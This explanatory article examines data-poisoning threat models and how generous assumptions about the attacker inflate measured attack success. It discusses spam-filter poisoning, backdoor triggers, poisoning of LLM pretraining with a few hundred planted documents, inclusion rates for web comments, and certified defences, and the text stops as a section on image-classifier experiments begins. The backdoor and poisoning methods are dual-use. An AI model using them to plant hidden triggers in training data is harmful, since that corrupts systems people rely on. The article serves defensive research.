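# Data poisoning threat models that favour the attacker, and how they bias estimates of attack success

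## Data poisoning and the assumptions made about the attacker

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds items to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters items already there, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers developed the first known attack of this kind in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attackers have many opportunities because collecting and labelling data in a controlled setting is slow and expensive, and many developers instead take theirs from the web, public repositories or users.

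Researchers usually estimate the danger of data poisoning by poisoning a dataset, training a model on it and counting how often the attack works. They first need a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Many researchers give their attacker more access, knowledge or luck than a real one would usually have. Such attacker-favourable assumptions can raise the measured success rate well above what the same attack would achieve against a system in use.

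### A poisoned spam filter

An early experiment from 2008 shows both the attack and the assumptions behind it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes, a popular email filter. SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam), then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message into a verdict: legitimate, spam or unsure. If the training set holds S spam and L legitimate messages, and a word occurs in s of the spam and l of the legitimate ones, its raw score is

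(L × s) / (L × s + S × l).

The attacker sends the victim spam full of ordinary words. Because the messages are spam, the victim's system labels them as spam, and after the next retraining it treats the ordinary words as signs of spam. For example, in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 attack emails that all contain the word raises its score to 0.83.

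In the experiments, attack emails that made up 1% of the training messages led SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker added, because the attack emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens (words and similar units) as the whole original mailbox. The result also depends on what Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption, which is that the attacker's emails reach the training set. Their main reason for assuming this is that a system that retrains on all incoming mail will train on whatever anyone sends. They leave aside the possibility that someone inspects the data before training.

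### Three kinds of poisoning and three ways to train

Researchers usually classify poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning.

Indiscriminate poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. One example is flooding a spam filter's training data with ordinary words so that it blocks legitimate mail. Most people will switch the filter off once it throws out a third of their legitimate mail.

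Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, which the attacker leaves unaltered, while the model works normally on everything else. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, imagine a company that sends spam containing a competitor's name until customers' filters block the competitor's real promotions. Nelson and colleagues tested this type of attack by sending 300 attack emails to an inbox of 5,000 and letting the attacker guess 30% of the words in the message to be blocked. The attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 target messages.

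A backdoor is a behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is in the input. In the standard example, a traffic-sign classifier works correctly on ordinary signs but classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a yellow sticker on it. Backdoors require more of the attacker than other kinds of poisoning do, because somebody has to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use. NIST describes them as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.

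How much the attacker can tamper with depends on how the victim trains the model. A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights and learns everything from the collected data. A victim who fine-tunes downloads someone else's trained model and adapts it with a smaller dataset. Often only the final classifying layer changes, while the feature extractor, the earlier layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, stays the same. Victims without the computing power for either may outsource the training. A dishonest trainer can then tamper with the data, the training procedure and the resulting weights. The one constraint is that the victim will check the model's accuracy before accepting it, so ordinary indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, makes no sense in outsourced training.

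Calling the outsourced case "data poisoning" stretches the term. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, limit it to attacks that alter only the data, and call interference with the training procedure model poisoning. The distinction matters because a malicious trainer's success rate is weak evidence of how well an outsider who can only plant documents would do.

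Large language models go through more than one of these settings, because developers first pretrain them on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune them into assistants. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attacks at both stages in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They regard tampering with the public web as practical. They say an attacker might also infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less well.

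### What a threat model has to specify

The attacker's goal includes more than the kind of poisoning. It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer or just any wrong answer, and whether the attack has to stay hidden. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the attacker wants a model that behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge cover the training data, the model (including its weights, the training algorithm and that algorithm's settings) and the test inputs. Cinà and colleagues added test inputs to the list because earlier researchers had not mentioned them explicitly, although some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance exactly which input the model will see.

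A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and training procedure. A black-box attacker has at most partial knowledge, or can only query the model and see its outputs. In most black-box poisoning so far, the attacker collects similar data, trains a substitute model and designs the poison against it, hoping that the poison will also work on the real model. NIST puts a separate "gray-box" category between the two, for attackers who know, for example, the architecture but not the weights, or the model but not its training data. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), by Suciu and colleagues, offers a framework for grading such partial knowledge. It also introduces StingRay, a targeted poisoning attack, and reports that the attack was practical on four classification tasks.

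These labels are coarse because they don't distinguish what the experimenters know from what the attack requires, so a reader has to check both. NIST classifies the spam-filter attack as white-box because the attackers knew the algorithm, the features, the training data and the model, but the simplest version of that attack needs only a dictionary of the victim's language.

The attacker's capability includes the poisoning budget, which is the amount of data the attacker controls, and control of labels. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the items' content, and their labels still look correct. NIST considers the clean-label case realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools assign its label. However, clean-label backdoors typically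 need more poisoned items. Some threat models compensate for the restriction on labels by allowing a much larger budget. Cinà and colleagues describe indiscriminate clean-label attacks in which the attacker can change a far larger part of the training set, but each item only slightly. Capability also includes control of test inputs, which a backdoor attacker needs and other poisoners do not.

### Success rates and budgets

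The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. In the notation of Fendley and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

ASR = (1/n) × [F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₙ)],

where F(x) is 1 if the attack works on test input x and 0 if it fails. For outputs such as insulting text, where success comes in degrees, F can take values in between. A backdoor study averages over inputs that contain the trigger. In a targeted study each trial is often a fresh attack with its own target, and there the average can mislead. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that some targets are much easier to poison than others, so that a mean over randomly chosen targets hides how an attack does on the hardest ones.

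Not every study reports a rate. In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. They measured the rise in perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is) and counted an increase above 50 as a success. In another experiment, the trigger switched the model from English to German, and the success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that changed language. Whatever the measure, the result is conditional on the attacker having everything that the threat model grants.

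Researchers state budgets either as a count of items or as a fraction of the training set, and the choice can change how large an attack looks. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, because developers train larger models on more text. Earlier work on pretraining had fixed the fraction instead, for example at 0.1%, which for the 13-billion-parameter model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Fixing the fraction therefore assumes that the attacker's resources grow whenever the developer enlarges the dataset, which does not happen automatically for a real attacker. The unit also matters, because in the spam experiment a small share of the messages contained most of the words.

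### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Eight assumptions recur in the literature. Each of them raises measured success by a different route.

| Assumption | How it raises measured success |
|---|---|
| A large share of the training data | The poison outweighs the clean examples that would otherwise correct it. |
| White-box knowledge | The attacker can tune the poison to the exact model and training procedure. |
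| Exact knowledge of the test input | The poison has to work on one known input, not on its variations. |
| A frozen feature extractor | The model's internal picture of the poison and the target stays as the attacker planned it. |
| An unaltered trigger | The model meets precisely the pattern it learned, free of changes in light, angle or wording. |
| Guaranteed inclusion | Failed attempts to get an item into the dataset never enter the calculation. |
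| No filtering | The poison does not have to get past deduplication, quality filters or human inspection. |
| No later training | The experimenter measures the effect before further clean training can weaken it. |

Some attacks depend entirely on the extractor being frozen. In feature collision, the attacker slightly alters a training image until the extractor gives it almost the same internal representation as the target image. A classifier fine-tuned on top of the extractor then gives the target the poisoned image's label. If the victim also updates the extractor, the two representations move apart and the attack fails. Even when the extractor is frozen, the attacker has to know its details, because a different extractor may represent the same images differently.

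The last three assumptions in the table matter most for language models, where a long pipeline lies between a web page and a finished assistant. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that planted text will reach the training data, and criticise earlier researchers for ignoring how developers curate what they collect. They estimated the inclusion probability, the chance that an item the attacker tries to plant ends up in the final training set, at about 0.13% for comments on web pages, so an attacker needs roughly 770 attempts for every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples directly. That is a reasonable way to find out how much poison a model tolerates, but it leaves out the difficulty of getting the poison into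 the training data.

Later training can remove part of a poison's effect. Graf and colleagues found that models preferred the attacker's claims less strongly after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor faded slowly as training continued on clean data. A poison's retention is the share of its effect that survives such stages. Many attack papers do not measure retention. Of the 65 that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, 23 dealt with whether the poison persists through fine-tuning.

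### The criticism in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*

Cinà and colleagues made the general case against such assumptions in a passage headed "Unrealistic Threat Models". In their view, many published threat models poorly represent what an attacker could do in the real world. They say designers still need these models to test systems in the worst case, but how well the attacks would work against realistic production systems is unknown. An accurate estimate requires assumptions less favourable to the attacker, and the survey sketches some guidelines for choosing them.

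The survey's plainest example concerns how much of the training data the attacker controls. Feng and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues both designed indiscriminate attacks on deep neural networks in which the attacker controls almost the entire training set. The survey calls it unsurprising that poisoning works under those conditions. Attackers can usually poison a training set because its developer gathers data from many sources, but this also makes it hard for any one attacker to control a substantial part of the data. The survey concludes that nobody yet knows whether indiscriminate poisoning can seriously damage deep networks in practice.

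The example is a little unfair to Fowl and colleagues, whose paper concerns "poisoning for secure dataset release". Their poisoner is a data owner who alters a dataset before publishing it so that others cannot train a useful model on it. Such an owner does control everything in the dataset. The assumption favours the attacker only when someone applies the result to an outsider trying to sabotage another person's model, and the survey warns against this kind of transfer.

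A subtler problem is that some researchers tune and test an attack on the same inputs. The survey names two well-known targeted attacks on image classifiers, *Poison Frogs* by Shafahi and colleagues and *Witches' Brew* by Geiping and colleagues. In both, the attacker optimises the poison to make the model misclassify a few specific test images, and the experimenters then score the attack on the same images. Other researchers had optimised on one set of images and measured on another. Using the same images produces higher success rates but doesn't guarantee that the attack would work if the images varied even slightly. If the target reaches the model through a camera, for example, the attacker cannot know the lighting or angle beforehand. Tests of backdoor triggers have a similar weakness, because only a few studies had examined how the attack performs when lighting or camera position changes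 the trigger pattern. Most had inserted the pattern digitally, nearly unaltered.

Assumptions that favour the attacker are appropriate for some purposes. NIST says that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and that the main reason to study them is to test systems against worst-case adversaries and help evaluate defences. The clearest case is a certificate, which is a proof that an attack within a stated budget can do no more than a stated amount of damage. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) allows for an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture, the settings and even the model's parameters at every step of training. No real outsider knows that much, but a guarantee that holds against such an attacker also holds against anyone who knows less and can do no more.

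An attack experiment offers no guarantee of this sort, and the gap that the survey described in 2022 has not closed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still leaves to future work the cases where the attacker has partial knowledge or controls only a limited part of the training pipeline, and where the defender validates the data before training. It also leaves out stronger attacks, such as optimised poison and more adaptive triggers, because the experiments covered only two representative methods. The study therefore assumes conditions that favour the attacker but does not test the strongest attacks. Nelson and colleagues did something similar in 2008. They guaranteed that the attack emails would enter the training set, but only with the label "spam", and remarked that emails labelled as legitimate could have made more powerful attacks possible.

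## When a favourable assumption gives an upper bound on risk

A threat model that gives the attacker unrealistic advantages provides an upper bound on risk if researchers measure the most damaging attack it allows. If even that attack does only modest damage, real attackers, who lack those advantages, should do less. Researchers usually test only one attack or a few, and the damage from those may not be an upper bound.

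### Nested sets of attacks

Let T be a threat model and A(T) the set of all attacks that it allows. Each attack a does some damage D(a) to a particular victim, measured for example as a rise in test error or as an attack success rate. The worst-case risk under T is the most damage that any of these attacks does:

V(T) = max D(a), over all a in A(T).

Now take a realistic threat model T₁ and a generous one T₂, whose attacker can do everything that the realistic attacker can, and more. A(T₁) then lies inside A(T₂). The most damaging attack in A(T₁) also belongs to A(T₂), so the maximum over the larger set is at least as high:

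if A(T₁) ⊆ A(T₂), then V(T₁) ≤ V(T₂).

Many attacker-favourable assumptions enlarge the set in this way. An attacker who knows the victim's architecture can ignore that knowledge, and one who is allowed to plant up to 1,000 items can plant ten. But a threat model that is generous in one respect and strict in another may not contain the realistic one. For example, Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter experiment guarantees that the attacker's emails are included but fixes their labels as "spam". A real attacker might get fewer emails in but have some of them labelled as legitimate, which the experimental attacker cannot do. The worst case under the experiment's assumptions is therefore not an upper bound on what the real attacker can do.

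The inequality also does not show how far apart the two worst cases are. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two adversaries who each corrupt a share η of the training examples. The "malicious" adversary can replace only examples picked at random. The "nasty" adversary sees the whole dataset before choosing which examples to corrupt, so it is at least as powerful.

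The attacker's extra power under nasty noise matters little if the learning algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of data. If an efficient algorithm can learn a problem with error ε under malicious noise at rate η, another efficient algorithm can learn it under nasty noise at the same rate with an error of about ε(1 − η) + η. For η = 1% and ε = 1%, the error rises to about 2%. The gap can be very large if the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, for any number r there are problems that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy at a malicious noise rate of η, while no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy at a nasty noise rate of η/r.

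### Why one experiment does not supply the bound

An experimenter who assumes T₂ picks one attack a from A(T₂) and measures D(a), not V(T₂). Because V(T₂) is a maximum, D(a) ≤ V(T₂), so the result is a lower bound on the worst case under T₂. The realistic worst case V(T₁) is also at most V(T₂), but it can be larger or smaller than D(a).

Suppose the best attack would succeed 80% of the time under the generous model and 50% under the realistic one. An experimenter who tests a mediocre attack under the generous model might measure 30%, which understates the realistic risk despite the advantages granted to the attacker. If a different experiment under the generous model measured 90%, then V(T₂), the best attack's success rate under that model, would be at least 90%, but V(T₁), the equivalent rate under the realistic model, could still be anything from 0 to 100%.

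The same thing happens in experiments. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether data poisoning can do as much harm as a gradient attack, in which a participant in distributed training sends corrupted updates to the model. To compare the two fairly, they gave both attackers the same unusual powers. Each attacker knows the model's weights throughout training and can inject something new at every step. Neither sees the clean training data, but each has a similar dataset. A gradient attacker could directly send any update that a poisoned image can cause, so the poisoning attacks are a subset of the gradient attacks.

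The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing gives 10% accuracy. In one set of runs, 5% of the updates were malicious and the victim used Multi-Krum, a rule that keeps only updates close to one another. With the same threat model and victim, one gradient attack left the model's best validation accuracy at 63.2%, while another, designed to get past defences of this type, reduced it to 15.0%. Anyone who had run only the first attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

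The poisoning results depended just as much on the victim's training method. Poison making up 1% of each batch caused training to collapse in three of four runs with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest standard training method. The same amount of poison barely affected models trained with Adam, which rescales each update, lowering the best accuracy from 67.1% to about 66%. Direct gradient attacks at the same 1% level reduced Adam-trained models to random guessing, or about 10% accuracy. The experiments therefore show only that the best possible poisoning attack would leave an Adam-trained model's accuracy somewhere between about 10% and 66%.

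Bouaziz and colleagues say they are studying a worst case, and call their threat model "impractical" for now. They list four assumptions for later work to relax: the attacker's similar dataset, access to the weights, freedom in shaping the poisoned images, and the chance to intervene at every step. They tested the third, and the attack weakened as they required the poisoned images to look more like real ones. They claim that poisoning a small minority of the data can make a neural network useless under these conditions. One successful attack is enough to prove this, so the generous assumptions do not undermine the claim.

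A researcher can infer a limit on the realistic risk only if the realistic attacker's options all lie within the experimental attacker's and the tested attack is close to the best one available. If D(a) falls short of V(T₂) by at most δ, then V(T₁) ≤ D(a) + δ. Without a value for δ, the measurement gives no limit, and running more attacks cannot supply that value, because someone may always find a better attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) makes this point about attacks on deep networks. Their success rates had been found to depend heavily on the evaluation settings, but someone might still develop stronger adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

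The upper bound also holds only if the victim, the metric and the targets are the same. A result for stochastic gradient descent is weak evidence of the risk to a company that trains with Adam. Overall error may rise only slightly even when the model fails completely on one particular input. The average success rate over random targets is not an upper bound for an attacker who can choose an easy target.

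### From a measured rate to a real-world risk

V(T) also takes for granted that somebody attacks, with all the powers that T grants. The chance that a real attack succeeds depends on several earlier steps:

P(success) = P(attempt) × P(access) × P(inclusion) × P(effect).

Each probability is conditional on the previous steps having happened. Someone has to attempt the attack, then get access to a place where the developer collects data, such as a web page or a contractor's account. What they put there has to survive collection and filtering, and the poison that reaches the training set has to work on the finished model. Experimenters who add the poison to the training set themselves measure only the last of these probabilities.

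In an example with invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that someone tries to poison a certain model in a given year, a 50% chance that they get access, a 2% chance that the item they plant ends up in the training set, and a 90% chance that it then works. The chance of a successful attack that year is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.0018, or 0.18%, and the experiment's 90% is 500 times as high.

That calculation gives the attacker one try. If planting items is cheap, the attacker can plant 200, and if the fates of the items are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

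1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

If the attack needs only one item, the overall probability rises to about 8.8%, and the experiment overstates the risk by a factor of ten instead of 500.

Many attacks need more than one item, so the inclusion factor rises from near 0 to near 1 over a fairly narrow range of attempts. Suppose the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the training set, the number that Souly and colleagues used, and that each again has a 2% chance of getting in. With 10,000 attempts, about 200 documents get in on average, and the chance of reaching 250 is below 0.1%. With 15,000 attempts, the average is 300 and the chance is above 99%. When attempts are easy to make, the inclusion probability therefore mainly affects how many the attacker needs. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% for web comments could be a serious obstacle or a trivial one, depending on how quickly the attacker can post.

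Independence is a strong assumption. If the planted documents resemble one another, a single filter may remove them all, making 200 attempts hardly better than one. Large numbers of attempts may also attract attention. The factors affect one another, since people are more likely to try a cheap attack, and the poison's effect depends on how much of it gets into the training data.

For a given poison, victim and number of included items, the measured effect is an upper bound on the overall chance of success, because the other factors it is multiplied by are at most 1. The bound does not apply to an attacker who has a more effective poison than the one tested.

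### What no learner can avoid

Some results in learning theory deal with the worst case directly. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner who receives labelled examples, each of which an adversary may replace with probability η. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the rule to be learned, the distribution of the data and the learner's internal state. The learner has to achieve an error below ε whatever the rule and the distribution. Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible for almost any class of rules unless

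η < ε / (1 + ε).

The proof shows that an adversary can make two rules indistinguishable to the learner. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a modern version, in which the rules disagree only about an input v that makes up a share ε of the data. Suppose the correct label for v is positive. Uncorrupted examples label v positive at a rate of (1 − η)ε, and the adversary uses every corrupted example to label v negative, at a rate of η. When (1 − η)ε = η, both labels appear equally often. If the other rule were correct, the adversary could do the reverse and produce the same data. The learner therefore cannot determine which rule is right, however much data or computing power it has, and a wrong guess gives an error of ε.

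Solving the equation for η gives the limit in the theorem. The learner can get its error below 10% only if fewer than about 9.1% of the examples are corrupted. Equivalently, an attacker who corrupts a fraction η of the examples can force an error of at least η/(1 − η), which is about 1.01% when η is 1%.

The adversary in the proof uses very little of the power that Kearns and Li grant it. It repeats one mislabelled input and does not need to look inside the learner. The bound therefore also holds for much weaker attackers, provided that they know a suitable input and can add enough copies of it. The attack works because the adversary can choose which errors to introduce. When labels are wrong at random, efficient algorithms can learn some classes of rules even at noise rates close to 50%.

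For this model, the best error achievable with non-random predictions is also known. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error of about η/(1 − η), which matches the lower bound. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, Blanc (2026) showed that a learner whose predictions are partly random can halve this error. Blanc also notes that the lower bound for non-random predictions relies on one "heavy" input that recurs in the data. Where no input recurs in this way, non-random predictions can do about as well as random ones.

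The worst-case error of η/(1 − η), about 1% when 1% of the training data is poisoned, applies to the best possible learner. The SpamBayes filter was not one, so the theorem is consistent with its misclassifying 36% of legitimate mail at the same poisoning rate. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing. The theorem limits only overall error, and an overall error of 1% can consist entirely of mistakes on the one input an attacker cares about. It also doesn't limit backdoors, because it covers error on clean data, where inputs containing the trigger may never occur.

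### A backdoor from one poisoned item

A backdoor attack can succeed with only one poisoned item. Earlier theorists had proved this only for attackers who knew the whole training set or the exact distribution of the data. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that, even without this knowledge, an attacker can use one poisoned item to make a linear classifier, with high probability, give the attacker's chosen label to every clean input once the trigger is added. They also proved related results for linear regression and a common type of neural network.

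The attacker must know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its regularisation strength (how heavily it penalises large weights), the model's architecture and output range, and an upper limit R on the length of the clean input vectors. For regression, the attacker must also be able to query the poisoned model. For neural networks, the attacker must also know how sharply the output can change near the poisoned item, and the theorem requires wide layers and weights that stay within a bounded distance of their random starting values during training.

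One poisoned item can be enough because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data. The clean items then do little to counteract a poisoned item that points in that direction. But the poisoned item may have to be very large. In the theorem for linear classification, its length must exceed roughly n × τ × R, where n is the number of training items, τ limits how closely any clean item aligns with the poison, and R is the maximum length of a clean item. If n were 10,000 and τ were 0.1, for example, the poisoned item would have to be more than 1,000 times as long as R. A file format with a fixed range of pixel values would rule out such an item, and a simple outlier filter might too.

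In practice, the attack may work with far smaller items than the worst-case formula requires. Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success on standard datasets with such items. If the clean data leave some direction unused, such as a pixel that is always blank, the length an item needs no longer depends on the size of the training set.

Peinemann and colleagues assume that the poisoned item reaches the training set and that the attacker can alter test inputs, and they explicitly exclude detection. Their theorem therefore gives a lower bound on worst-case risk for an attacker who knows little about the data but faces no filter. It shows that an attacker's ignorance of the training data is weak protection, at least for these models. It gives no estimate of how often such an attack would work on a system that checks its inputs.

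### An upper bound that comes with an attack

An upper bound has to cover every attack in A(T), including those nobody has thought of. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such a bound for a defender who discards outliers and then trains a simple classifier on what remains. The attacker knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, and adds poisoned points equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean set. Steinhardt and colleagues admit that these assumptions may seem generous to the attacker, but they argue that security should not depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out a system's details.

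Let F be the set of points that the outlier filter accepts, and let θ be any setting of the classifier's parameters. The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier fits a point. Define

U(θ) = (average loss on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss on any single point in F).

Any poisoned point that survives the filter lies in F, so its loss under θ is at most the highest loss of any point in F. The defender picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data, and that total is at most U(θ). Since losses are never negative, the loss on the clean data alone is also at most U(θ). Every θ therefore gives a valid upper bound, and the task is to find the θ that gives the lowest.

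The algorithm for this alternates between finding the point in F where the current classifier has the highest loss and adjusting the classifier to reduce its loss on that point. The points it finds also form an attack. If the loss is convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, the gap between the loss this attack causes and the upper bound shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A small gap is evidence that the attack is nearly optimal, and an ordinary attack experiment provides no such evidence.

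The bound assumes that error on the training data is close to error on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean points that strongly affect the classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore call their bounds approximate.

The first defence tested was an "oracle" filter, which knows the true centre of each class and rejects points too far from it. On MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, the certified test error was at most 7% even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data. On Dogfish, another two-class image dataset, it was at most 10%. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4% on either dataset. Two simpler attacks, one that flipped labels and one that adjusted poisoned points step by step, did clearly less damage than the algorithm's attack, so testing only those two would have made the filter look safer than it was.

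IMDB movie reviews were much easier to poison. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a sentiment classifier's error from 12% to 23%, despite the oracle filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the task, so an attacker has many ways to do damage with poisoned data that doesn't look like an outlier.

Real defenders don't know the true class centres, so Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with a filter that estimates the centres from the data, including the poison. They could still certify both datasets when the added poison was at most 5%. At 30%, the poison shifted the estimated centres so far that the filter let harmful points through, and the error rose from about 1% without poison to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and 22% on Dogfish. The 7% bound was correct for the oracle filter but not for this one, which shows that a bound for one defence may not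 hold for another, even a very similar one.

The method does not extend to ordinary neural networks because their loss is not convex. An attacker could try to steer training into a bad local minimum, and the upper bound would no longer hold. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a developer who suspects poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues intended the method for comparing defences at the design stage.

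### Certificates from majority votes

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies neural networks by changing how the developer trains them. The developer splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one classifier on each. A fixed function assigns each item to a part based only on that item, so adding or removing one item never moves the others. All k classifiers then vote on how to classify each new input.

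An item that the attacker inserts or deletes affects only one part, and so changes at most one vote. A vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two. If class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction stays the same for any number of insertions and deletions up to

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋.

The maximum runs over all other classes c′, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Ties go to the class with the lower number, so t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a lower number than c, and 0 otherwise.

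In an invented vote among 50 classifiers, class 3 gets 30 votes, class 5 gets 14 and class 1 gets 6. Ties go to the lower-numbered class. The certificate is (30 − 14)/2 = 8, because switching eight votes from class 3 to class 5 produces a tie at 22 each, which class 3 wins. Switching a ninth could change the outcome. If the runner-up had been class 2, it would have won the tie, so the certificate would be (30 − 15)/2 = 7.5, rounded down to 7. Altering an existing image counts as one deletion plus one insertion, so a certificate of 8 covers only four altered images.

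On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 classifiers to certify at least half of the test images against 509 insertions or deletions in the training set. On the harder CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they used 50 classifiers, and the median certificate was nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set. The ensemble's ordinary accuracy was only 70%. A certificate cannot exceed half the number of classifiers, so stronger guarantees need more classifiers, but each one then has less data to learn from. With 250 classifiers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 56% and the median certificate to five.

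Restricting the attacker allows much larger certificates. If the attacker can change labels but not images, each classifier can safely learn from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. Levine and Feizi used this method to certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, with 89% accuracy. Both the smaller set of attacks and the better-trained victim contribute to the improvement.

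Each certificate applies to one test input. When Levine and Feizi report the share of inputs that are safe at a given budget, they assume that the attacker can use the whole budget separately against each input. An attacker who must use one set of poisoned data against the whole test set may do less harm, so their figures are pessimistic as a measure of overall damage.

The same certificates cover backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided the trigger does not already work on a model trained without poison. This condition is needed because a large enough alteration to the test input may mislead even clean classifiers. One poisoned item of the kind that Peinemann and colleagues describe could completely corrupt one of the 50 classifiers and still change only one vote.

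### Loose certificates and the gap below them

Certificates can greatly understate how much poison a system tolerates. Levine and Feizi's proof allows for an attacker whose every poisoned item switches a classifier's vote from the winning class to the runner-up. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each classifier learned from its own part of the data, about 1,000 images, and one bad image among 1,000 will often change nothing. A certificate of nine guarantees safety up to nine changes, but an attack with ten could still fail.

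On the text datasets, Steinhardt and colleagues found a wide gap between their upper bound and their best attack. To make the bound computable, they let the attacker use fractional word counts, which no real document has, so the bound may be too high. Their method for converting these points into possible texts was also imperfect, so their attack may have been weaker than the best possible one.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning* later improved on the voting method by reusing each training item in several classifiers, which gives stronger guarantees, although for a slightly different victim. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any learner can withstand. If the conjecture is true and each classifier learns as much as possible from the little data it gets, voting methods come within a constant factor of that limit, though the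 factor can still be large for a particular system.

A certificate and an attack are most informative together. If U(T) is the damage that a certificate rules out exceeding, then for any attack a in A(T)

D(a) ≤ V(T) ≤ U(T).

For MNIST-1-7 with the oracle filter and 30% added poison, the attacks reached at most 4% error, and the certified upper bound was 7%. If the two assumptions behind the certificate hold, a stronger attack could add only a few percentage points to the error.

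For a realistic attacker, the two ends of the range call for opposite assumptions. The lower end has to come from an attack that this attacker could carry out. The upper end can come from a certificate for a much more powerful attacker, because nesting carries it down:

D(a₁) ≤ V(T₁) ≤ V(T₂) ≤ U(T₂), where a₁ is an attack in A(T₁).

| Evidence, for the same victim and metric | Worst case under the generous model T₂ | Worst case under the realistic model T₁ |
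|---|---|---|
| An attack that only T₂ allows | Lower bound | No bound |
| An attack that T₁ allows | Lower bound | Lower bound |
| A nearly optimal attack under T₂, with a proven gap δ | Lower bound; upper bound after adding δ | Upper bound after adding δ |
| A certificate for T₂ | Upper bound | Upper bound |
| A certificate for T₁ only | No bound | Upper bound |

The first row describes a typical experiment with attacker-favourable assumptions. It can refute a claim that a defence stops every attack under T₂, but it gives neither a lower nor an upper bound for a realistic attacker. The two methods described here also give no upper bound for most deep networks, because Steinhardt and colleagues' bound requires a convex loss, and Levine and Feizi's applies only if the developer trains dozens or thousands of separate models and has them vote. For a single network trained on all the data, researchers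 can still raise the lower bound by testing which attacks work without the attacker's added advantages.

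## Experiments that take away the attacker's advantages in image classification

Researchers can measure how much a favourable assumption raises an attack's success rate by repeating the experiment without that assumption. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) did this for four well-known attacks on image classifiers. They reproduced each attack under roughly the conditions of its original paper, then changed the conditions and measured the success rate again.

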